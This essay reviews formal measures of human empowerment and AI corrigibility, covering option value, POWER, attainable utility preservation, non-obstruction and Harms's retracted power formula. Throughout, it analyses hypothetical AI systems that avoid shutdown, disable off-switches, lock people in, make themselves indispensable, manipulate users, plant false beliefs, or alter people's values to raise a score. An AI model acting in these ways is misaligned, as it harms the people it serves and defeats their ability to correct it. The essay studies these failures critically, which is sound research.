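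Here Q(s, Aⁿ) is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts in state s with the actions Aⁿ, and q is the lowest average it may accept. In practice, the agent is given a weight μ, which is 0 if it cares only about empowerment and grows as the goal becomes more important.

The measure quantifies how many options an agent loses by committing to a goal. In a nine-by-nine grid, an agent with no goal had an average of 1.93 bits over two steps. As μ increased, the average fell towards zero, because in most cells only one course of action was good enough.

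In another grid, the shortest way to the goal led through a narrow tunnel, and the agent lost one point at every step until it reached the goal. With μ at 0.03, the agent stopped at the tunnel entrance. At 0.04 it stopped one cell inside, and at 0.17 it reached the goal. Catenacci Volpi and Polani describe the waiting agent as cautious, since a new goal might appear at any time. But no new goal appeared in this test, so the waiting agent kept losing points for options it never used.

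Keeping options open worked better when the future really was uncertain. In one test, the goal moved to a random place after five to eight steps. Over 10,000 runs, an agent that had taken a longer route around the tunnel did at least as well after the move as one that had taken the shortest route. In another test, with two goals, the agent stayed on a path that led towards both until it had to choose one. A sensible person treats options the same way, keeping them while that takes little extra effort and using one when the time comes. But for an assistant to do this on someone's behalf, a designer has to supply the person's goal and a value of μ, and in the tunnel, whether the agent ever arrived depended on whether μ was 0.03 or 0.17.

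Cannell's proposal to learn people's short-term values avoids the need to write down a task for every situation. It would allow the meal at home and probably the submarine trip, and Cannell may well be right that short-term wishes are much easier to learn than long-term ones. But somebody has to decide where the short term ends, and the choices that close off the most options tend to depend on long-term wishes. People marry, take religious vows or leave their country for good because of what they want from the rest of their lives. An assistant that used empowerment in place of their long-term values would try to stop them.

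## Option value and attainable utility across many possible goals

Using an option does not in itself raise a person's empowerment. Economists, by contrast, treat an option as worth keeping only because someone may later want to take it. A measure built on that idea should ignore options that nobody would take, and maximizing it should leave people free to take the ones they want.

### The gain from choosing later

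Option value is the expected result of choosing later, when one knows more, minus the expected result of the best choice one could make now:

option value = E[max u(x, θ)] − max E[u(x, θ)].

Here x is an option, θ is whatever one doesn't yet know, u is how good the result is, and E is the average over the possible values of θ.

OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that a government can either preserve or clear for farming. The government knows the value of the farmland but not of the forest, which might contain valuable genetic information. Suppose the farmland is worth 50 and the forest is equally likely to be worth 100 or 20. A government that has to decide now should preserve the forest, for an expected value of 60. If it can learn the forest's value first, it will keep a forest worth 100 and clear one worth 20, for an average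 of 75, so the option value is 15. The option value would be zero if the government learned nothing while it waited, or if the farmland were worth less than 20, because then no discovery could change the decision.

Economists use "option value" for several related quantities, and they call this one quasi-option value. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) describes it as the value of learning, given that one waits. It is never negative, because someone who learns more can still make the choice they would have made anyway. But it leaves out what is lost by waiting. If clearing the forest now would also bring in 30 of farm income in the meantime, and the forest would bring in nothing, clearing is worth 80 and waiting is worth 75. The government should then clear it at once, even though the option value is still 15. Similarly, the woman with €64,000 should go on her voyage if it is worth more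 to her than whatever else the money might later buy.

Option value, the difference between the two terms, is not safe to maximize. Suppose a woman has one job offer, which she will rate 10 out of 10 whatever happens. A man has two offers and will rate one of them 9 and the other 0, but he can't yet tell which. His option value is 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 and hers is zero, although she is better off. An assistant that maximized option value would exchange her situation for his. It should instead maximize the first term, the expected value of the best later choice, which requires knowing how people might come to rate their options.

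### Menus and future tastes

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, showed when a person's ranking of menus has this form. Apart from requiring a complete and transitive ranking, the theorem has two conditions. A menu must be at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it. And if adding the items in B to menu A makes it no better, adding them to a larger menu that contains A must make that no better either. With a finite number of items, a ranking meets these conditions exactly when it follows the formula

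V(A) = Σ max u(x, s), with the maximum over the items x in A and the sum over s.

Each s is a taste the person might turn out to have, and u(x, s) is how good item x would be under that taste, weighted by how likely the taste is. Kreps's theorem is that the person chooses among menus as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. He does not assume that they have such tastes in mind.

The traveller with a train and two buses shows how this differs from counting. On half the days she will want to read, and rates the train 10 and either bus 4. On the other days she will want to stop at the shops, and rates the train 4 and either bus 10. Any single vehicle is worth 7 on average. Two buses are also worth 7, but the train and one bus are worth 10. Adding a second bus to the first therefore adds nothing, while adding the train adds 3. The independence axiom behind counting rules out this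 result. The formula also ranks one good apple above two rotten ones, if the person would prefer the good apple whatever their tastes turned out to be.

In Kreps's formula, an option adds value only if it would be the best on the menu under at least one possible taste. If there is a 1% chance that the person will want it, it adds 1% of the improvement it would then make. Twenty idle switches add nothing unless the person might come to prefer one setting to another. The formula therefore gives idle options no value, as long as the list of tastes is right.

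Different lists of future tastes can produce the same ranking of menus in Kreps's model, so an assistant could not recover the tastes from the ranking. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, solved this by using a richer set of choices, which makes the set of future tastes essentially unique. They also allow for people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves, such as a dieter who would rather eat at a restaurant that serves no dessert.

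People can also be wrong about their future tastes. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, compare people's choices among menus with their later choices from those menus, and work out when the two match and when a person has completely overlooked a taste they later turn out to have. Someone who has never imagined wanting to leave their home town may see no value in a passport, and an assistant that relied on their ranking of options would let it expire. A designer could add tastes the person has not thought of, but would have to decide which of the countless possible tastes to include.

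### Power as an average over reward functions

The average attainable utility that Turner and colleagues call POWER is a measure of the same kind, with a probability distribution over reward functions in place of the list of tastes. For a state s and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

R is a reward function drawn from the distribution, and V* is the highest total discounted reward an agent can get from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, so it stays finite as γ approaches 1.

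A short calculation gives the score of n/(n + 1) for an agent that can settle in any of n final states with independent random rewards between 0 and 1. The best of the n rewards is below x only if all of them are, which has probability xⁿ. The expected best reward is therefore

∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n/(n + 1).

Committing to one state before learning the rewards gives 1/2, so the option value is n/(n + 1) − 1/2.

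| Final states | POWER | Option value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

Unlike empowerment, POWER levels off as options increase. A panel of twenty switches gives anyone 20 more bits of empowerment, but it raises the POWER of a free person with a million possible lives by less than a millionth. It still raises the prisoner's POWER from 0.50 to almost 1, about the same as the free person's. Levelling off is also a disadvantage when someone loses options. Going from a million possible lives to 100 lowers POWER only from about 1.00 to 0.99, so an assistant that maximized POWER would give up very little to prevent this loss.

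The calculation treats the rewards as independent, which is unreasonable for near-duplicates. A train and 100 buses of different colours give 101 final states and a score of 0.99. If all the buses always have the same reward, the expected best reward is that of two independent draws, or 0.667, the same as with one bus. If there is a 1% chance that the traveller cares about colour, in which case all the rewards are independent, the score rises to 0.670.

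The same change solves the earlier lamp problem. With independent rewards, the lamp behind the shut door scored 0.86 and the open door 0.80. If the reward depends only on where the person is, the lamp's score falls to 0.67, so the assistant opens the door.

So the distribution over rewards determines what counts as an option, and the designer judges what matters when choosing which rewards rise and fall together. Few people would object to counting buses to the same destination as one option. But a designer who thought all religions were much the same could count those as one option too, and a country with one permitted church would then score as high as a country with ten.

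Turner and colleagues avoid picking a distribution, which suits their aim of predicting what unknown machines will do. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. A result holds for "most" reward functions if at least as many of these reassignments support it as oppose it. In a toy world where an agent can shut itself down or enter one of two rooms, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the reassignments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised this to at least three-quarters.

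Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reassignments may be more likely than others in practice. This matters for an assistant that serves people, because nearly all the reassignments describe goals that no person has.

Even with a sensible distribution over reward functions, the state with the most POWER may not be the best next step for most goals. In one of their examples, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with 2/3, but going north-east is optimal with probability 2/3. This can happen because POWER is an average, so a large gain under a few reward functions can outweigh a small loss under many. An assistant that maximized POWER could therefore choose a step that most people would regret.

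POWER also assumes that people make the best possible use of their situation. By this measure, someone choosing a lottery ticket has the power to win, because one of the available tickets is the winner. Turner and colleagues suggest calculating the score from the best plan the agent knows. In a world where five final states have independent uniform rewards and two of them are almost impossible to find, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2. One that knows how to reach the three easy states scores 3/4, and one that can reach all five scores 5/6. The revised score accounts for what the agent knows, but still doesn't account for which states are worth reaching.

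### Preserving what someone could attain

Attainable utility preservation uses a goal set to limit harm instead of to expand what people can do. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues give an AI agent a main task with reward R, together with a list of auxiliary goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at goal i if it took action a in state s and pursued that goal from then on, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty for an action is

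penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The number λ sets how cautious the agent is. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes more able to pursue almost any goal. The full method got the best result in all five small grid worlds used for testing. A version that penalized only losses succeeded in four but disabled its off-switch in the fifth.

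All of these are the machine's own abilities, and they can stay high while a person loses most of theirs. A robot that locks someone in a room and keeps the key can let them out at any time, so it loses very little ability to pursue its auxiliary goals, but the person can no longer do most of what they could do before. To protect people, the Qᵢ have to measure what people could attain.

The penalty should then also be limited to losses. Opening the door in the corridor raises the person's attainable utility for "be in cell 4" from 0 to 1, and a penalty on all changes would discourage opening the door as strongly as shutting it. But with that limit, an assistant that disables its own off-switch is penalized only if one of the goals in the set requires the person to be able to turn it off. The estimates also become harder to make, because the machine in the experiments learned by practice what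 it could attain itself, and it can't learn what a person could attain in the same way.

A bad goal set also lets the assistant preserve the wrong things. Suppose the set contains 100 goals that the person can attain with certainty, each worth 1. Two are leaving the house and seeing friends, and the other 98 are arrangements of a switch panel. With λ at 0.67, the value used in the main experiments, locking the front door lowers the assistant's score by 0.67 × 2/100, or about 0.013. Disconnecting the panel lowers it by about 0.66. If the assistant's task is worth 1, it will lock the person in whenever that improves the result by 2%, but it will disconnect the panel only if that improves the result by more than 66%.

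The finding that five random goals were enough does not remove this problem. Turner and colleagues attribute it to a correlation between goals, where an action that makes one goal harder to attain tends to affect the others too. This explanation is plausible for an agent that can wedge a crate into a corner or get itself shut down. But locking the front door has no effect on a switch panel indoors, so measuring random goals about the panel would not detect that the person has been cut off from their friends. Turner and colleagues suggest that a small set of goals somewhat relevant to the task may work in more realistic settings, but somebody has to choose those goals.

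Choosing λ is a separate difficulty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that the original method has no principled way to set λ and no guarantee about how often things go wrong. It proposes adjusting λ while the system runs to keep the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes within a limit. Designers then have to decide which outcomes are undesirable instead of guessing λ. That decision is easier to discuss, but it is more openly a judgement about values.

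Preserving what people can attain also does nothing for those who start with very little. An assistant that leaves a prisoner in the cell has preserved everything the prisoner could attain. Non-obstruction is a related proposal that checks each goal separately instead of adding them up. It would stop the assistant from trading friends for switches, but it would still allow the assistant to leave the prisoner in the cell.

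### Does empowerment converge with long-term values?

A designer would not need to choose a goal set if nearly all goals recommended the same course of action. This is the central claim of *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. Cannell's argument has four premises:

1. Power helps with nearly every long-term goal.
2. As people plan further ahead, the best plans for different goals become more alike, and the plan that maximizes power approximates all of them.
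3. What people value is mostly long-term, or will become so, and an AI system can learn their short-term wishes separately.
4. A capable AI system will have a good enough model of the world and of other agents to estimate people's power as well as its own.

An AI system that maximizes people's power will therefore do roughly what they would want in the long run, without having to learn their long-term values.

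The fourth premise is the least troublesome in principle, though one commenter doubted that anyone has a robust concept of empowerment. The commenter had no idea, for example, how to spend a trillion dollars on empowering a pet turtle. Cannell replied that the designer would build the measure into the system as its objective, so the system would not have to learn the concept from examples.

The first premise is hard to deny, but it supports less than the argument needs. People often conflate the claim that certain things, such as money, would help an agent achieve its goals with the claim that the agent will pursue them. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates the two. Thorstad would find money useful but would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law also matter. The paper is about whether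 AI systems will seize power from humanity, but the distinction also applies to assistants. An assistant that maximized Thorstad's power would object to the robbery only if it would reduce his future power.

Values of this kind limit how much power people want at every stage of their lives. Another commenter on the essay noted that a person might want others to have power, fear being corrupted by it, or prefer to be unable to destroy the sun with a typo. People with such values do not want as much power as possible, however patient they are.

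Thorstad shows why the theorems about "most" reward functions give the second premise only weak support. In Thorstad's example, Dreamland replaces the shutdown state in the toy world with two rooms. Dreamland is a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. Someone who relies on the theorem can accept this, or can reply that a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much the same. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with the second answer, but it depends on what the states are like, and the argument from counting states then no longer works.

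An assistant that maximizes people's power would give them a thousand ways of counting sheep in Dreamland rather than ten different lives. If the rewards are independent and uniform, Dreamland scores 0.999 and the ten lives score 0.91. Giving every way of counting sheep the same reward lowers Dreamland's score to 0.50, but this fix, like the one for the buses, requires a judgement about which differences matter.

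Cannell also defends the second premise by arguing that human values change. Errors in a model of them grow over time, so a designer who takes the uncertainty seriously should assume a maximum-entropy distribution over future values, the one that builds in the least information. Cannell argues that maximizing empowerment is equivalent to serving that distribution. But in Turner and colleagues' model, the maximum-entropy distribution for rewards between 0 and 1 makes them independent and uniform, so the position of an idle switch matters as much as a home. Although we know very little about what people will want in a thousand years, we have reason to doubt that they will care about the switch.

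The argument is weakest for values about how people use the long run. Two people might spend 50 years building the same fortune, after which one wants to protect a wilderness and the other wants to cover it with monuments. An assistant that maximized power could help either of them for the first 50 years. If each year counts β times as much as the one before, the share of the total weight that falls after year 50 is β⁵⁰. That is 0.5% when β is 0.9, 61% when it is 0.99 and 95% when it is 0.999. As the two people become more patient and β approaches 1, their early plans converge, but they also care more about the later years in which they disagree, so empowerment captures less of what they want.

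A commenter made this objection to Cannell, who had written that the values furthest from empowerment are the ones most likely to change. The commenter replied that those values determine whether the far future contains a rich and varied society or something worthless. Cannell expects a varied society anyway, because its members would still be intelligent agents with different aims. That may be right, but it is a prediction about what powerful agents will do, and a score that is equally high for the wilderness and the monuments does not make it more likely.

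## Measures that compare what happened with what would have happened

Someone who wanted a wilderness and got one may have had no say in the matter. If they were in control, the land would have filled with monuments had they wanted monuments instead. Several measures of control test for this by comparing the outcomes under different wishes a person might have had. They register control only if the outcome changes with the wish. But an AI system can often influence the imagined cases as well as the real one.

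### Non-obstruction

Alex Turner, the lead author of the work on power-seeking, proposed non-obstruction in 2020. Unlike attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues applied to a machine's own abilities, it concerns what a person can attain. An AI system is non-obstructive for a goal set if a person pursuing any goal in the set would do at least as well with the system on as with it off:

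V(P, on) ≥ V(P, off) for every goal P in the set.

Here V(P, on) is how well the person does by goal P when they pursue it with the system running.

In Turner's example game, the person can choose either donuts or dogs when the AI is off. When it is on, the AI chooses instead, and it can also choose pancakes, which the person could not get alone. Any of these choices obstructs some goal the person might have. Pancakes, for instance, obstruct a person who would rather have dogs. The AI follows one policy and does not know the person's goal, so to avoid obstructing any possible goal, it has to leave them a choice. It could do this by giving them money and switching itself off.

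An AI that does nothing also passes. The problem is more serious when the "off" case is terrible. If a hostile AI would otherwise destroy humanity soon afterwards, a system that kills everyone first leaves hardly any goal worse off. Turner acknowledges this and attributes it to judging the system by its effects instead of its intentions.

A critic pointed out that a mediocre "off" case causes trouble too. Suppose people left to themselves would rush into a plan that serves only one of their 100 possible goals. If an AI persuaded them to wait, that goal would lose 1 point and each of the other 99 would gain 10. Non-obstruction forbids this because one goal loses, but it allows the AI to speed up the rushed plan, which would gain 1 point for that goal and nothing for the others. Turner suggested tolerating small losses, for example by requiring only that each goal get 98% of what it would have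 got with the AI off. The critic agreed that this would handle the likely cases, though somebody still has to decide how much loss to tolerate. Turner also stressed that non-obstruction is a way to think about why people want to be able to correct AI systems, not an objective for training them.

### How far a person can change the AI's policy

Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it lets people correct it and does not manipulate them. Turner proposed a measure of one part of this, adapted from empowerment. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation, and the measure is the most information that the person's policy now could carry into the AI's policy at a later time n:

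max I(human policy now; AI policy at time n), with the maximum over all distributions of human policies.

If a person can install any one of 1,024 policies in the AI, the measure is 10 bits. If the AI disables the terminal that people use to reprogram it, the measure is zero. A robot that copies the person's movements also scores zero, because its policy of copying never changes.

The measure is a channel capacity, so it can be maximized in the same degenerate ways as empowerment. Ten yes-or-no settings for how the AI would respond to events that will never happen are worth 10 bits. An AI that always installs the opposite of what the person asks for also scores 10 bits, because the request can be inferred from the result. Turner adds that an AI could kill the person just before adopting the policy they asked for and still score highly. One commenter noted that the maximum is taken over human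 policies that include ones nobody would follow, so an AI that accepted corrections only from people who entered its torture chamber could count as highly corrigible. Turner did not propose the measure as a solution and considers it unsafe for a capable AI to optimize.

### Harms's formula for power

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested in 2024 that an AI should aim for corrigibility alone, and tried to define it mathematically. The definition rests on a formula for the power of the principal, the person whom the AI serves:

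power(x) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)].

- x is the environment, including the AI and how it behaves.
- v and v′ are two value functions, each of which rates every possible outcome. Harms draws them independently from a fixed distribution Q, which gives simpler value functions a higher probability.
- d is the outcome when the person really has values v′ but acts as someone with values v would.
- d′ is the outcome when the person has values v′ and acts on them.
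- E is the average over all these draws. Both outcomes get their rating from v.

Oddly, the person in d acts on values they do not have. Harms included this case to separate being obeyed from being understood. If the outcome is good according to v, the person's action must be the reason, since nothing else about them points to v. The subtracted term, E[v(d′)], is a baseline for how good the outcome would be according to v if the person acted on unrelated values. Harms meant it to make zero represent powerlessness.

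Harms illustrates the formula with Queen Alice, who rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If her servants bring what she ordered only 70% of the time, and each of the other dishes 15% of the time, her meals are worth 44.5 on average. The baseline is 13.3, the average of the three ratings, so her power over her diet is about 31. With servants who never make a mistake, it rises to about 57. But if they ignore her orders and bring what she wants, judging by her body language, her power is zero, although her meals are better than in both other cases.

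A reader asked whether an AI with this objective would manipulate people into making requests that are easy to satisfy. Suppose pizza is the easiest food to provide and the AI makes everyone order it, whatever they want. The action is then the same whether it comes from v or v′, so d and d′ have the same distribution, the two averages cancel, and power is zero. The formula handles this case well, and would do so even if everyone happened to like pizza.

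### An AI that ruins the world to raise the score

Harms retracted the formula a year later in the same series of essays, after finding that an AI could maximize it by making the world terrible. For example, suppose there are two equally likely value functions. One rates outcome A at 1 and outcome B at 0, and the other does the reverse. Both rate a ruined world at −10. People's actions reveal which outcome they are asking for, and the AI can also read their real values directly, as Alice's servants did.

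An obedient AI brings about whatever outcome the action specifies. The action in the first average comes from v, so the outcome's value under v is always 1. In the baseline, the action comes from v′, which matches v half the time, so the average value under v is 0.5. The obedient AI scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Now consider an AI that ruins the world whenever the person's action matches their real values, and obeys otherwise. In the first average, v and v′ agree half the time, which leads to ruin, and differ half the time, which leads to obedience. The average is (−10 + 1)/2 = −4.5. In the baseline, the person always acts on their own values, so the AI always ruins the world, and the average is −10. The score is

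−4.5 − (−10) = 5.5,

or 11 times the score for obedience. Making the ruin worse raises it further. If both value functions rate ruin at −100, the AI scores 50.5.

In real life, people act on the values they have. Someone who wants A asks for A, and because the request matches their values, the AI ruins the world. The AI would obey someone whose request didn't match their values, but that mismatch occurs mainly in the hypothetical cases the formula considers. The closest real case is a slip of the tongue, so in practice this AI would carry out only the orders that people gave by mistake.

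Harms had considered whether an AI might exploit the baseline, and had reasoned that it could not do much harm there because it sees v′, while the rating comes from v. But the AI does not need to know v if there are outcomes that almost any value function rates badly. Harms had warned from the start that the mathematics was certainly wrong somewhere, and had called the subtracted term somewhat worrying, but no reader seems to have noticed the flaw. Harms found it only while working through a toy problem.

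### Testing the repairs

Harms considered two changes to the formula. One drops the baseline and keeps only E[v(d)]. The other keeps the baseline but adds a third value function, v*, so that the baseline also describes a person who acts on one set of values but holds another. The table gives the scores in the example with two value functions. Its last row adds a case that Harms's retraction does not analyze, in which the AI grants each request in a way that the person making it would rate at 0.9 and someone with the other values would rate at −10.

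| What the AI does | Original formula | Baseline dropped | Third value function added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the action | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always brings about A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ruins the world if action and values match, otherwise obeys | 5.5 | −4.5 | 0.25 |
| Grants requests in a way the other value function abhors | 5.45 | 0.9 | 5.45 |

Adding v* makes obedience score higher than ruin, but only by 0.25. That margin stays the same however bad the ruin is, because its badness appears equally in both averages and cancels. The minus sign also still rewards harm in the last row. An AI asked for a wilderness would gain by creating one that horrified everyone who had wanted something else. This matters a good deal if some of those people live next to the wilderness, or if the person who asked for it might later change their mind.

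Another suggestion, from a reviewer of Harms's proposal, was to subtract only half the baseline. This works with two value functions, where obedience scores 0.75 and ruin 0.5, but fails with three. If each of three equally likely value functions rates its own favourite outcome at 1, the other two at 0 and ruin at −10, obedience scores 0.83 and ruin 2.33.

Of these changes, only dropping the baseline altogether puts obedience first in every row. It also keeps what was useful about the formula, since an AI that ignores the person's actions still scores lower than one that follows them. Harms worries about how this version handles unclear instructions. Suppose that 80% of the probability in Q goes to value functions that favour A, and that the person says something that fits A and B equally well. Under the original formula, every response then scores zero. With the baseline dropped, bringing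 about A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.2, so the AI acts on what is typical according to Q. Getting a clear instruction would raise its score to 1. But if gathering resources would help with most value functions in Q, the AI may start gathering them before anyone has asked.

The stated basis for choosing Q is simplicity, but the choice is also a judgement about what people are likely to care about. A wish about the position of a light switch is much simpler to describe than a wish for a good marriage.

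The shorter formula also gives less weight to the real case, in which people act on their own values, as the number of value functions grows. That case makes up half of the average when there are two value functions, but only a millionth when there are a million equally likely ones, each with its own favourite outcome. Ruining the world in the real case then lowers the AI's score by only 0.000011. A perfect maximizer would still obey, but a system trained by trial and error might never detect so small a difference. Averaging only over people who act on their own values would give the real case its full weight. But it would also give full marks to the servants who read Alice's body language and ignore her orders, which Harms introduced the mismatched person to prevent.

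### When the real case looks nothing like the imagined ones

*Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* describes how the same gap could appear in training. Its author had proposed rewarding an AI for a causal connection between what people want and what happens. For example, to train an AI to plan the food for a meetup, a designer would pick a dish at random in each training round, have people ask for it, and reward the AI if they got it. The AI would have no reason to manipulate anyone, because nothing it does in training affects which dish people ask for. It would just look for evidence of which dish they had asked for.

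At a real meetup, people respond to what the AI suggests, for example by objecting to veal after it proposes veal. One such objection could be a coincidence, but a long run of them shows the AI that it is no longer in training, where people's statements are based on a randomly chosen dish. If each apparent reaction had a one in ten chance of occurring by coincidence in training, six in a row would occur there one time in a million. What the AI did after such a run would hardly affect its training reward, so it might stop respecting what people said. According to the essay, the approach could still work for a stop button, where a single sign that someone wants the AI to stop is enough, but it gets exponentially worse when people need to keep steering.

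*Corrigibility Transformation* proposes scoring each action by how well it would have served the AI's original goal if the AI had rejected all updates. The AI then loses nothing by accepting a shutdown or a new goal. In simple navigation puzzles and in tests with language models writing code, systems trained this way accepted both, and still performed well when no update came. The method does not reward the AI for a difference between what happened and what would have happened, but it depends on the original goal being reasonable to pursue until somebody changes it.

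### Choosing a baseline

A subtracted term that an AI cannot influence is a constant, so it does not affect the AI's choices. If the AI can influence the term, it can raise the measure by making the term smaller. Mutual information subtracts the variety in outcomes that a person's actions do not explain, and reducing that variety need not hurt anyone. But the incentive is dangerous when the subtracted quantity is how well people fare, as in Harms's baseline. Option value has the same defect, since an assistant can increase the gain from choosing later by making the best choice available now worse.

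Non-obstruction uses its baseline as a minimum instead of subtracting it, so an AI may still lower the baseline far enough to pass, but it gains nothing by lowering it further. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) studies a version that compares the outcome with shutting the AI down after it has already acted, and points out that an AI can meet this condition by making itself indispensable. Suppose life in a town rates 0 before an AI takes over the water supply and removes the manual valves. Life under the AI rates −3, but shutting it down would cut off the water, which rates −10. The AI outperforms shutdown by 7 points, so a sensible resident will leave it running, even though the town is worse off than if the AI had never been switched on.

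Carey and Everitt close this loophole with a condition they call caution, which requires the expected result of shutting the AI down to be at least 0. Here 0 is a fixed neutral level that the AI cannot move by removing valves. The AI must also shut down whenever someone tells it to, and it must ensure that the person is vigilant, meaning that they ask for a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping. Together, the three conditions guarantee an expected result of at least 0. The AI stops whenever continuing would be worse, so the expected result is at least as good as if it always stopped, which caution puts at 0 or above.

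They also show why it isn't enough for an AI to work out what people want. In their example, a chatbot manipulates users into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite, so it shuts down exactly when it should. But if a user's values changed so that they wanted only to be obeyed, the chatbot would score −1, compared with 0 for shutting down. It therefore obstructs that user, whereas a chatbot that neither manipulates nor disobeys users would not.

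The guarantee depends on knowing what counts as worse. Caution and vigilance both refer to the person's true utility function, as Carey and Everitt acknowledge, and a designer who had that function could build an AI to maximize it. They suggest approximating caution by favouring actions with small or reversible effects, and supporting vigilance with AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan. Neither method needs the full utility function, but Carey and Everitt expect existing methods to be insufficient in some cases, because the guarantee requires the person to be vigilant with probability 1.

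## Raising the score by changing the person

An AI system that makes people more vigilant changes the people as well as their situation. An AI system can raise any measure of what a person can do by changing the person, because each measure depends partly on what the person is like. Empowerment depends on the actions their body can perform, and effective empowerment depends on their habits. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power depends on how well the person would pursue each possible goal. A measure of how well people can get what they want depends on what they want. Some ways of changing the person are benign, such as giving them glasses or a course in bookkeeping, but others are much worse.

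### Faster bodies and steadier minds

The simplest way to raise a person's score is to make them faster. If someone on the infinite grid learns to take ten steps in the time of five, their empowerment rises from 5.93 bits to 7.79. A typist who doubles their speed goes from 47.5 bits to 95. Typing lessons would achieve this, but so would a drug that left the person too restless to sit still. A person who sleeps eight hours a night would gain 50% more time to act if they never slept, and the formula doesn't account for whether they like sleeping.

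Effective empowerment went up when the person who always walked left began to wander at random. It can also reward an assistant for making people unreliable. When keeping a promise and breaking it lead to different outcomes, someone who keeps 99 promises in 100 scores 0.08 bits per promise. They would score a full bit per promise if they kept or broke each one at random with equal probability.

Heitzig and Potham's measure of power allows a person's rationality to vary with their circumstances, and they note that this gives the robot an incentive to bring about circumstances in which people are more rational. They expect it to teach useful skills, provide information and settle conflicts fairly. But suppose a person has 16 possible goals and would attain whichever one they had with probability 1/2. With the setting Heitzig and Potham favour, the measure squares each probability before adding,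 so this person has log₂(16 × 1/4) = 2 bits of power. If they never failed, they would have 4 bits. Removing their doubts, daydreams and second thoughts could therefore raise the score as much as quadrupling the number of goals they could attain at the same odds.

### Beliefs that make people easier to coordinate

Heitzig and Potham also warn that their robot's incentives might lead it to give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour if the truth would make those people's goals harder to attain.

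For example, suppose ten households live behind a dike, and the more of them work on it, the safer all their homes are. Each household will work only if it expects the others to stay at home. The robot tells each one that nobody else is coming, so all ten turn up. Their homes are now safer, which helps them with most other goals, and the robot's score rises.

Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase measured total human power. But that defence holds only if the measure includes everything that matters about power, and the measure doesn't count whether people have an accurate view of their neighbours.

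### A mind that wants only resources

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell asks whether an AI that maximized people's power would change their brains and values so that they cared less about company, sex and games, and answers "yes and no". At first the AI would do better to improve itself, although influencing people with clever words would be an easy gain. Once human minds became the main limit on human power, the AI would start to change them. Cannell expects most such changes to be in people's long-term interest, but accepts that some human values might disappear.

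Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised an objection in the comments. Suppose an AI spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to a person on Tuesday. Alternatively, suppose it spends Monday brainwashing the person to be hungrier for power, so that from Tuesday onwards they gather more resources themselves. The first is good and the second is bad, but Byrnes could not see how the formula would treat them differently.

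Empowerment at any given moment is a maximum over everything the person could do, so having more money raises it immediately, but wanting money more does not. However, Cannell's AI adds up power over all later years, and what people own in those years depends on what they wanted earlier. Suppose that having n thousand euros lets a person bring about n different outcomes. A woman has €32,000, and the AI can either earn another €32,000 for her or get her to drop her friends and take a second job until she has earned it herself. Either way she ends up with €64,000, which gives her 6 bits of empowerment, so the two plans score the same apart from the delay.

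Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people could, almost by definition, generate wealth more effectively than a brainwashed person could. This is probably true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the AI can both generate wealth and brainwash people, and Cannell had already described influencing people with words as an easy gain. Making people richer also gives the AI a reason to change how they spend their money. If the woman spends a quarter of her €64,000 on a voyage, her score falls by 0.42 bits, and the AI can replace the money or talk her out of going. The loss would be the same if she were a thousand times richer and still wanted to spend a quarter. Replacing the money would then take €16 million, but talking her out of the voyage might take no longer than before.

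Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, extends the argument to the distant future. An AI that favours hoarding power would foresee that people might later spend theirs, and could prevent this by removing the desire to do so while enhancing their minds. Byrnes gives the example of friendship. Automatically enforced contracts might coordinate people better than trust does, so the AI could set up the contracts and delete feelings of friendship, which might make people more powerful.

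Cannell offered two answers. The first was to have the AI maximize people's power at a fixed date, such as 2048, so that its score would not depend on how they used that power afterwards. Byrnes agreed that this would avoid the specific problem. But until that date, the AI would still score higher if people wanted only to accumulate power. Cannell's second answer was to give the AI a conservative definition of who counts as human, so that it could not change people too much. Cannell said any scheme needs this, because otherwise an AI could absorb people into itself and count its own power as theirs.

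### Freeing people by removing their wishes

Isaiah Berlin found a similar fault in one of his own definitions of freedom. If people are free when nothing stops them from doing what they want, a tyrant can free them by conditioning them to stop wanting what he forbids. Berlin concluded that freedom depends on how many options are open to a person, including options they don't want.

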